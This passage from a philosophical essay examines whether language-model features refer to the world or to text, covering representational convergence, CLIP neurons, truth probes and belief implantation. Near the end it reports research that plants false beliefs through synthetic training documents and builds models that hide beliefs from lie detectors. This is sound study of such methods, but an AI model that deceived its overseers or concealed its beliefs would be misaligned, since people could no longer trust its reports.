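Every route from a cat to a text model's feature passes through somebody's thought about cats. A photograph can skip that stage. If a cat walks past a garden camera that switches itself on when something moves, the image depends on the cat, the light and the lens, and nobody has to be thinking about cats:

cat → light → camera → photograph → feature

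If a feature were active on both a photograph of a cat and the word "cat", the causal routes traced back from the two inputs would first meet at the cat itself, whereas the routes from words in different languages always meet before reaching the cat. But people chose most of the pictures that models receive. Someone pointed a phone at the cat, kept the best shot and perhaps wrote a caption, so human thoughts about cats can shape the photographs too.

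### Two models with no shared data

Researchers can study what a text-trained model's features are about by comparing it with a model trained only on images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model that gets better at predicting either has to capture more of that world. The paper also argues that few internal arrangements can serve many tasks, so models that do more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

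*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, where "reality" means the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the idea of a statistical model of reality is unclear. It argues that if the statistical model is inside the networks, then either the networks literally have knowledge or the phrase is a metaphor, and neither reading clarifies the hypothesis.

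The evidence is easier to pin down. We can't compare the two models' states directly, because one model may describe an input with 768 numbers and the other with 3,200. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and found each item's k nearest neighbours in each. If Aᵢ is the set of pairs whose pictures are nearest to picture i, and Bᵢ is the set of pairs whose captions are nearest to caption i, the score is the average over all pairs of

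|Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

Suppose pair 1 is a picture of a cat on a wall and its caption, and we compare k = 3 nearest neighbours. The nearest pictures belong to pairs 4 (a kitten), 9 (a dog on a wall) and 17 (a tabby), and the nearest captions belong to pairs 4, 17 and 30 (an advertisement for cat food). Pairs 4 and 17 are in both lists, so pair 1 scores 2/3, or about 0.67. If the two models' neighbours were unrelated, the average score for n pairs would be k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours that Huh and colleagues used.

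They found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of vision models, though the match was never close in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the language model OpenLLaMA and the vision model DINOv2 and reported a score of 0.135. This means the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten neighbours, about 14 times as many as chance predicts. DINOv2 is trained, without captions, to give the same output for differently altered versions of one image, so it can't have learned the match from words.

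### Chance agreement and real agreement

Bigger models can score higher on measures of similarity without having more similar representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One is width, the number of values in each vector. Some measures compare all the pairwise similarities in one model with all those in the other, and they make even unrelated sets of vectors look alike when the vectors are long and the sample is small. The other is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while a 32-layer and a 24-layer model give 768, and the best of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

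To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, and repeated the whole search, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With invented numbers, a wide, deep pair that scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30 gets a corrected score of 0.14, while a smaller pair that scores 0.20 against a threshold of 0.02 gets 0.18. The order of the two pairs has reversed.

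Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction removed much of the trend on the measures that use all pairwise similarities. On the best known of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another but not on how all the items are arranged overall, and they renamed the hypothesis after Aristotle.

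Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give another reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. When they compared language models using CKA, pairs with random weights scored 0.864 and trained pairs scored 0.612. The models also agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems.

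*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and depend on distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, and counts the links that the two models' trees share. This measure kept its upward trend after the correction, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour scores across the 204 pairs.

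They then made distances count, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models and t sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when t is 1 and 0.39 when t is 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.1, the local measure kept 39% of its original score and the global measure 35%. Any weight below 1 lowers the score, so the drop alone tells us little. The more telling result is that as the tolerance shrank, the advantage of larger models shrank too. Larger models agree more about which things go together, in small groups and across the whole sample, but much less about how far apart they are.

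### More neighbours to choose from

A sample of 1,024 captioned pictures may contain only two cars. A vision model and a language model will then both match them as nearest neighbours, even if the two models measure similarity differently. Koepke and colleagues used larger samples, which contain more close matches. With millions of pictures, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. The score for agreement between the two models on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger samples.

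When Koepke and colleagues always took the nearest 1% of the sample as neighbours, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the sample grew. But 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000. At that scale, the models share only a rough sorting into categories, which Koepke and colleagues would expect from overlapping internet data.

Captions leave a lot out, so they also tested whether fuller descriptions would close the gap, using captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement improved with length but levelled off by 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within single ImageNet categories, however, agreement reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, so the shortfall isn't simply a matter of fine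 detail. They use the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it, to describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten* and no single shared picture of reality.

This is good evidence against a fully shared representation, but it doesn't settle what either model's states are about. Two models could represent the same things and group them differently, as a mechanic may group cars by engine and a photographer by colour.

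The results also depend on the captions. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues when the captions are good enough. The table shows the correlation between 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and their agreement with the vision model DINOv3.

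| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same captions, cut by a model to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Short, written by a model | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |

With the better captions, some pairs of separately trained models scored above 0.3. That is well below the 0.5 typical of two models of the same kind, but higher than the scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match pictures with captions. So two models can agree on neighbours without being trained together, and training a model to connect words and pictures does not guarantee a higher score.

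### Moving a word into a picture

The strongest result for convergence concerns what internal states do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, gave each word a vector at a chosen layer of a model, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. The vector is

v = Jᵀu,

where u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and J records how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final layer, averaged over many passages. They did this for four language models, three of them trained only on text, and for Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. In Qwen3-VL they computed the vectors for the part of the network that processes images.

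They then looked for a rotation that would carry the vectors of one model onto those of the other. For 1,446 words w, with vectors a in the language model and b in Qwen3-VL, they chose the rotation R that minimises

Σ ‖Ra_w − b_w‖².

A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so if it also works on words that were not used to fit it, the two models must have arranged their words in roughly the same shape. To test this, Murphy and Brostow put two photographs of dogs side by side and added the rotated difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" to Qwen3-VL's internal activity for one half of the picture. They then asked the model what was in each half, and repeated the test with 24 pairs of objects.

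| What they changed in one half of the picture | Model reported the new object there |
|---|---|
| Added the rotated vector from a language model | 92% |
| Added Qwen3-VL's own vector for the change | 100% |
| Replaced the photograph with one of the new object | 90% |
| Nothing | 0.05% |
| Added a vector from a rotation fitted to mismatched words | 0% |

These vectors are defined by the words they lead to, so they resemble the features that prepare a model to write a word. Perhaps the rotated vector made Qwen3-VL say "elephant" without affecting how it processed the picture. Two checks count against the simplest version of this explanation. The vector changed the answer far less often when the picture was blank, grey or of an unrelated object (26–38%) than when it showed the original object (87%). And when Murphy and Brostow asked about visual attributes without naming any object, the answers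 moved towards the new object on 74% of questions, compared with 6% when they added no vector. But adding a word vector still changed the answer on a blank picture a quarter of the time, so part of the effect doesn't depend on what is in the picture.

GloVe vectors, which are computed from counts of which words appear together, also worked when rotated in the same way, but less well. They changed the answer on 51% of whole pictures. Much of the shared shape can therefore be recovered from these counts.

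Qwen3-VL was trained on text as well as pictures, so the connection that the rotation relies on may have been made by people. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow tested 19 networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories without any text. A rotated word vector raised the odds of the matching category about twentyfold. On the logarithmic scale they used, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. Two-thirds of the effect also appeared in closely related categories, as if the vector for "spaniel" had mostly added "dog".

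Even these classifiers depend on people, who chose the categories and sorted the photographs into them. Murphy and Brostow found less of this kind of agreement with language models in vision models that had learned without categories (0.140 on a nearest-neighbour score) than in networks with randomised layers (0.174). The ordinary internal activity of such models does match that of language models to some degree, but its effect on outputs seems to match only when human categories have shaped the output.

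### A shared world or a shared choice of what to show

Huh and colleagues prefer to explain similarities between text-trained and image-trained models by the world that both kinds of data record. Cats resemble one another and differ from buses, and both photographs and text would reflect this. Alternatively, the similarities may arise because the same habits shape what people choose to photograph and write about. Photographs and descriptions of weddings often include cakes, partly because weddings have cakes and partly because guests like to record them.

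He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes to measure how well one model's states for a picture and another's states for its caption predicted each other. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made little difference. Removing the background lowered the agreement, and removing the objects lowered it more. Agreement therefore depends more on what is in a scene than on the colours or orientation of the image. But photographers choose what to include in a scene, so the agreement could still partly reflect their choices.

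They also used a collection of AI-generated pictures in which people had picked the better of two for the same written prompt. For every pair of models, the preferred pictures agreed better with the prompts. These pictures aren't photographs, so the agreement doesn't require that a particular cat was ever photographed. The simplest explanation is that people prefer the picture that fits the prompt better, in which case the models match people's judgments about what the words describe.

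Averaging the language model's states for several captions of one photograph improved the agreement further, up to about ten captions. Captions of the same photograph mention different details, such as a cat's collar or the weather, and averaging would cancel these differences. The averaged state could then represent the scene itself, or only the parts of it that most people notice.

A better test would use pictures that nobody selected, such as footage from cameras fixed to cars or hidden in forests. Researchers could train one vision model on these and another on photographs from the web, with similar numbers of images and kinds of object, and measure how closely each agrees with the same language model. If the model trained on web photographs agreed much more closely, human selection would explain much of the match. If the two agreed about equally, the photographers' choices could not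 explain the match, although the writers' choices would still shape the language model.

Even agreement that came entirely from the world would not by itself settle what the states are about. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has proposed that a system could acquire reference by matching a language model's word vectors to a vision model's vectors for objects. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz replies that the methods for aligning the two spaces bring in meaning from outside, which he calls "semantic contamination". Murphy and Brostow's rotation is open to this objection because it starts from pairs of vectors that share an English word. Eichholtz also argues that a match in shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that the vectors lack the right history and norms. The point about shape is convincing, since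 a frog's brain wouldn't represent asteroids just because it happened to match their arrangement.

A defender of Huh and colleagues can treat agreement between the models as evidence about causes and leave the question of reference to another theory. If two witnesses who have never met describe the same burglar, the most likely explanation is that there was a burglar. But this argument weakens if the witnesses aren't independent, and the images and text used to train the models both come from the web, often from the same people.

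### Neurons that respond to pictures and names

Other models learn from pictures and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text, and learned from pictures paired with captions found on the web. Its training takes a batch of pairs and, for each picture i, penalises the model by

−log [exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))],

where s(i, j) is the similarity it gives to picture i and caption j. A matching term does the same for each caption. The penalty falls when a picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Nothing else about the picture matters, so if someone has captioned a photograph of a wolf "my husky", training moves the wolf towards "husky".

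Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 that single neurons in CLIP's image network respond to different kinds of picture. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, in costume and in drawings. The researchers compared such neurons with a cell that neuroscientists had found in a patient's brain in 2005. That cell responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

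The neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. These inputs are connected by people's use of the word "spider" for all of them, which the network would have learned from captions. The neuron isn't about a particular look, since the photographs and the written word look nothing alike, and it isn't about the word alone. It would also be odd to say that it is about spiders, because Spider-Man isn't one. Spider-Man doesn't exist, so pictures can converge on a fictional character just as descriptions in several languages can converge on a unicorn.

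The same researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP, choosing among several descriptions of the picture, classified the apple as an iPod. Whether this was a mistake depends on what CLIP's state for iPods is about. The state is mistaken if it is about the device, but correct if it is about the written word, which is there. If it is about whatever people would caption "iPod", the state is mistaken here but results from a usually reliable rule, because most photographs with "iPod" written on something probably do have captions that mention iPods.

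CLIP's mistake doesn't prove that it represents words and not things, because labels often mislead people about objects. A cook who reads "salt" on a jar of sugar forms a belief about salt, which is false because the jar contains sugar. CLIP's mistake differs from the cook's in that the apple was in plain view and nothing in CLIP's training rewarded separating what is written on an object from what the object is. If CLIP doesn't separate them, there may be no fact about which of the two its state represents.

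### The Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures

Templeton and colleagues' feature for the Golden Gate Bridge avoids one of these difficulties. They trained their sparse autoencoder only on Claude 3 Sonnet's activity on text, so no picture influenced which features it found. The feature was also active on photographs of the bridge, so their label passed a test it could have failed.

An uncaptioned photograph also separates the bridge from human talk about it, as the photograph of a cat did for the "cat" feature. This is the main thing pictures add to the evidence from languages, because a translated sentence is still human talk.

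Someone who thinks the feature is about what people produce can still widen its proposed content to "talk or pictures of the bridge". This is less natural than the bridge itself, because the talk and the pictures have only their subject in common. But the same kind of candidate fits the spider neuron quite well, so we can't dismiss it for every feature.

Claude 3 Sonnet is a model for both text and images. Its feature therefore shows that one model uses the same internal direction for both, and is no evidence that a text-only model would have arrived at the same direction unaided. The connection between the word and the photograph presumably came from training examples in which people had put the two together:

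bridge → photographer → photograph → person who pairs it with words → training → feature

People are still part of this chain, but with a captioned photograph the caption writer supplies the bridge's name, and the camera records its colour, towers and cables. With text, the model receives only a writer's description of the bridge.

### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

If images supply something that text leaves out, models trained with and without them should differ measurably. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only model and a grounded model represent concepts in the same way, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question. If they differ, they can't be equally good models of the human mind, and new data from people should eventually show which is better.

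Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words on how strongly they experience each thing through sight, smell, touch and other senses, and how much they use their hands, mouth or other parts of the body in dealing with it. Garlic scores high for smell and taste, and thunder for hearing. As *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* explains, researchers give a model adapted versions of the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's.

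Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from OpenAI and Google models, some trained on text alone and others also on images. The models matched people best on ratings that don't involve the senses, such as how pleasant a word is, less well on sensory ratings, and worst on ratings of bodily movement. The models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

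These models also differed in size and in the text they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images as well as one between otherwise identical models would. Still, we would expect an advantage concentrated in vision if the images caused it, since greater size should also help with smell and movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people learn concepts both through the senses and from language alone, and argue that studies of this kind can help separate the two contributions.

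A text-only model's poor match to human sensory ratings doesn't show that its "garlic" feature is about the word. A man born without a sense of smell might rate garlic's smell inaccurately, but he would still be thinking of garlic when he asked for less of it in his soup. The ratings are also a strange measure of contact with the world, because they describe people's experiences of garlic rather than garlic itself. A model could learn to match them perfectly from what people write about smells. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes recent work in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance, though this only gave the model more data about what people report when they smell things.

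### Whether images are necessary or sufficient

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. The comparisons bear differently on necessity and sufficiency.

Their case that images are not necessary rests on testimony and on fine-tuning that rewards true answers, and the comparisons don't replace that argument. The comparisons do weaken an objection to it, that text holds too little about the world for a model's states to be about anything in it. A text-only model's word vectors can change which animal another model reports in a photograph, so text evidently holds a good deal of information about how animals, vehicles and household objects are related. On Xu and colleagues' results, the comparisons weaken the objection less for movement. Even so, it is possible to think about a thing with little information about it,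 as people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms.

The claim that images are not sufficient is easier to defend. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models like CLIP place a picture near a caption because the two tend to occur together in the training data, which extends to images the method that text models use for words. We would therefore expect results like the spider neuron and the apple. The sensorigraph example, with its recordings from millions of lives, supports the same claim for a far richer supply of images.

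Even if photographs are not sufficient, they can contribute by giving a model information that is partly independent of what people think. Suppose most people misremember a country's flag and write that its top stripe is green when it is blue. Photographs of the flag will still show a blue stripe.

Whether this affects a model's content depends on what its training rewards. CLIP is rewarded for matching photographs to their captions, so a caption that mentions a green stripe pulls its representation of the photograph towards "green". A model that learns by filling in hidden parts of photographs is instead penalized if it fills in the stripe with green, whatever anyone thinks about the flag.

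That model no longer depends on writers, but it has a version of the toad's problem. Its training compares its output with the photograph, never with the flag itself. If the photographs had a yellow tint, it would score best by reproducing the tint. Cat images were easy to rule out as the content of a text-only model's "cat" feature, but they are much harder to rule out for a model that learns by completing photographs, because they are present every time the feature succeeds.

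## Tests in which what is written and what is true differ

To tell a feature about the world from a feature about text, an analyst needs cases where what people write is false, such as the misremembered flag, where photographs contradict the written descriptions. Suppose a researcher tests a feature on 1,000 statements, and what people usually write is true for 950 of them. A feature that perfectly tracked what people write, regardless of the facts, would match the facts 95% of the time, and the researcher might well label it "truth". Only the other 50 statements could reveal the mistake, and a sample of simple, uncontroversial statements might not include any like them.

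Researchers cannot change a fact such as Poland's capital for an experiment, so they have looked for cases where what is written already differs from what is true, or created such cases by writing false text and training models on it.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them for a Meta model with 33 billion weights. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81–83% of simple scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised the score only to 53–60%. The probes had learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences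 but not in negated ones.

A feature that seems to represent truth may instead represent how likely the sentence is as text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Meta's Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measures how strongly a statement's truth correlates with the log probability that the largest Llama 2 gives it.

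| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| "The Spanish word '…' means '…'" | 0.95 |
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| The city statements with "not" | −0.63 |
| The Spanish statements with "not" | −0.89 |

A probe that detects likely text should therefore do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on non-factual text whose final token was either the most likely or the hundredth most likely. It was accurate on the plain Spanish statements, but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

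Their truth probes did better. They averaged the model's activity over true statements (μ⁺) and over false ones (μ⁻), used the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ as the direction, and scored a new statement with activity x as σ(θ·x). In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller" counterparts classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes, which scored 0.97, with a classifier that receives only the wording, which scored 0.49, or chance.

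The same check exposes failures. The wording classifier scored 0.00 when trained only on "larger" sentences and tested on "smaller" ones, because swapping that one word turns a true sentence into a false one. In the same test, the 13-billion-weight model's probe scored 0.07 and the 70-billion-weight model's scored 0.55, so the smaller model's probe had mostly picked up something tied to the wording.

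Marks and Tegmark also added their direction to the 13-billion-weight model's activity on false Spanish statements. This moved the model's true-or-false output up to 85% of the way to its usual output on true statements. A direction derived from likely text moved it 70% of the way. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for these statements, so this test does little to distinguish them, and the evidence from negated statements is more convincing.

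### Truth and common belief

Besides likely wording, Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that had found any of these would have scored well on the statements they used. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own statements are simple and uncontroversial, so their results can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

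Demanding logical consistency doesn't help much. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. But as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, for any statement,

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1.

A direction for "true and commonly believed" can pass the test as easily as a direction for truth. In trials, the method usually found which sentences contained a negation, and its accuracy was 50–57%.

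Researchers take the labels from tables and reference works, so a probe is fitted to what those works assert. One of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences states that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann note is not unambiguously true. If a probe scores that sentence as true, the model's state may be a mistaken one about the senses or a correct one about what textbooks tell children. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the labels may not match what the model has learned, for instance if its training text never mentioned a particular city.

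Later papers make more modest claims about truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistent directions appear only in capable models, and allows that the probes may measure something other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the direction is distinct from negation only in the middle layers, that it shifts when the prompt asks for a judgment of truth, and that its accuracy can fall to chance when the judgment requires counting more than two items. The counting limit is weak evidence about content, because people also lose count of things they are thinking about. The dependence on instructions is a bigger problem for the view that a single state means "this is so".

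Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a direction separating true statements from false ones could arise from prediction alone. True statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones. A page claiming that the moon landings were staged probably contains other falsehoods, so a model that detects the first can better predict the rest. Their one-layer model first learned individual facts and only much later developed the direction. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

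This mechanism rewards distinguishing reliable from unreliable text, so an error that every reliable writer shared would presumably end up on the "true" side. On the world reading, the direction is a fallible detector of facts that has misclassified the error, whereas on the text reading it has correctly grouped the error with the other things reliable writers say.

Common misconceptions may not settle whether a probe tracks what is true or what is written, because a capable model's training text also contains the corrections. "A cat always lands on its feet" is widely repeated and false. If the probe scores it as false, the score may reflect the facts or what vets and encyclopaedias have written. To rule out the second explanation, a researcher needs a falsehood that nobody has corrected in writing, and she has no list of such falsehoods.

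### Training a model on a falsehood

A researcher can create a case in which what is written and what is true differ by writing the text herself. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, invented false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (they usually use 350°F). For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into a large, varied set of articles, textbook passages and papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

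The trained models repeated the claim and usually also used the false temperature when asked to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer from common sense reduced this only slightly. Models that had only received the claim in a prompt gave it up much more readily.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal states had also changed. They trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge statements and applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted claim and one with the fact it replaced. They counted a success only when the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the fact as false, for example 450°F as true and 350°F as false. This happened for most kinds of claim.

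In a stricter test, the team looked for any direction that could pick out the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Truth probe's verdicts swap | Stricter probe detects the falsehood |
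|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | mostly | no |
| Plausible earlier events | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | mostly | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | mostly | yes |
| Blatant errors | gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | yes |

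For plausible claims, a linear probe could not distinguish falsehoods the researchers had made up from things the model had learned in the ordinary way. Where the stricter probe did succeed, it may have been responding to a habit of the document writer rather than to disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents use more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on features for how normal a text is.

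The world reading takes the model's state to be about baking, which makes the state wrong, because the researchers have misinformed the model. The text reading takes the state to be about what is written, which makes it right. But a defender of the text reading has to specify which writing. People outside the laboratory still write that cakes bake at 350°F, so a state about what people generally write would also be wrong. The state is correct only if it is about this model's own training documents, and perhaps only the latest of them. Someone who holds this view can't also say that the model's states are about English usage or about what people say about cakes.

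Tests with blatant errors fit better with the view that features are about text than with the view that they are about the world. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A single state about the strength of gravity should give the same answer in both tasks, while separate records of what different kinds of passage contain would give different answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a student can also use a formula in an exam and doubt it afterwards, even though her thoughts are about physics and not exam papers.

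Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect without training a new model for each claim. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on documents about up to ten thousand invented facts, with each fact in a special tag before its document, to see whether it would then accept any new fact that appeared in the tag. To check its internal states, they converted its middle-layer activity into words while it answered and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up.

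In the original model, these words came up often when the tag held a false claim. In a model trained on documents about one falsehood, they came up for other falsehoods but not for that one. In the model trained with tags, a new false claim inside the tag produced no more of them than a true claim did. The same claims produced some when placed in the prompt without the tag, though fewer than in the original model.

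A tag in the prompt can determine whether a model internally represents a claim as false. Perhaps the model has learned to rely on the tag, and its internal states describe the world but are wrong whenever the tag is wrong. Or those states may be about what the current document takes for granted, in which case they are correct. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises a similar doubt about truth probes in general, which may detect how common a belief is, or what a person mentioned in the text would think.

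Internal measures are also least dependable on models trained to have unusual beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read internal activity or output probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but their accuracy dropped sharply on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A flipped result on a truth probe is therefore some evidence that a model has come to believe a falsehood, but not proof.

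### Things that do not exist

Unicorns and invented people provide a different kind of mismatch between text and reality, because some of them are written about extensively but none exist. If a model's internal states distinguished them from real animals and people, that might show some sensitivity to what exists.

Several internal signals seem to separate fake names from real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to do it, including a probe, a single neuron and a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on names the model doesn't recognise. Another uses the length of the vector that a name's token receives before any layer has processed it. This vector is shorter for unknown names.

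However, whether a model recognises a name is a separate question from whether the name refers to something real. A model would not recognise a real hamlet that no one has written about, but Hogwarts is as familiar to it as Oxford. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports that the small model Phi-2, when asked for the heights of mountains, correctly gave 3,724 metres for Mount Cook and gave about 2,800 metres for Mount Silverhorn, which is invented, with almost equal confidence. Its internal activity differed, since words such as "volcano" and "climbers" surfaced for Mount Cook and only a range of round numbers for Silverhorn. The paper denies that this difference marks Silverhorn as invented. The model had stored something about Mount Cook and nothing about Silverhorn, and we would expect the same contrast between a famous mountain and a real but obscure one.

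Well-known fiction avoids that confusion. Sutradhar and Roger gave models prompts of the form "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and recorded the probability of "real". The prompts covered 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, some famous and some invented for the test, such as the Ondari River. The original model separated the groups well. The model trained with tags kept most of this ability, but models trained on documents about a single falsehood did not. This suggests that a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones depends partly on the kind of text they appear in, and that training on a batch of sober documents about a falsehood can weaken it.

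Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared familiar fiction with invented words in 21 models. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a cartoon, while "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" comes from nowhere. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they retrained it with the fictional statements counted as true, or with the made-up ones counted as true, and calculated

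(true statements the probe accepted before but rejects now) / (true statements it accepted before).

If a probe first accepted 300 true statements and later rejected 60 of them, the score would be 0.2. In a parallel test of behaviour, the prompt contained 100 fictional or made-up statements before a question about a true one. Made-up statements generally caused more disruption than fictional ones, and the score in the behavioural test was often above 0.5.

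If the models' states are mainly about text, this result is natural, because people have established ways of writing about fiction but not about "Norminsk". But a person might show the same pattern. She knows which few beliefs to change when told to count Bikini Bottom as real, but when told that Norminsk is in Jamoates, she may start to wonder what else she has got wrong about geography.

Famous fictions are a weak test of whether a model's state is about the world or about what people write. A state that links unicorns with not existing is correct on both readings, since there are no unicorns and people write that they are mythical. The two readings differ only for things that never existed but that people wrote about as real.

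### A reader with a bad atlas

For most of the nineteenth century, many European maps showed the Mountains of Kong, a range in West Africa that does not exist. In the late 1880s the French explorer Louis-Gustave Binger travelled through the region and reported finding no such range. A model trained only on text from 1850 would presumably form a state for the Mountains of Kong much like its state for the Alps.

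A schoolteacher in 1850 who had never left England would also have said that there are mountains at Kong, because atlases showed a range there that did not exist. If we could run the same tests on her, a truth probe fitted to her brain activity would put "There are mountains at Kong" with the true statements. She would use the mountains in other reasoning, such as estimating how long a caravan takes to reach the coast, and defend their existence to a sceptical friend. Nothing in her brain would mark them as invented, as something might for mountains in a novel. Models give these results, or probably would, and we would say that the teacher has a false belief about Africa, not a true one about atlases.

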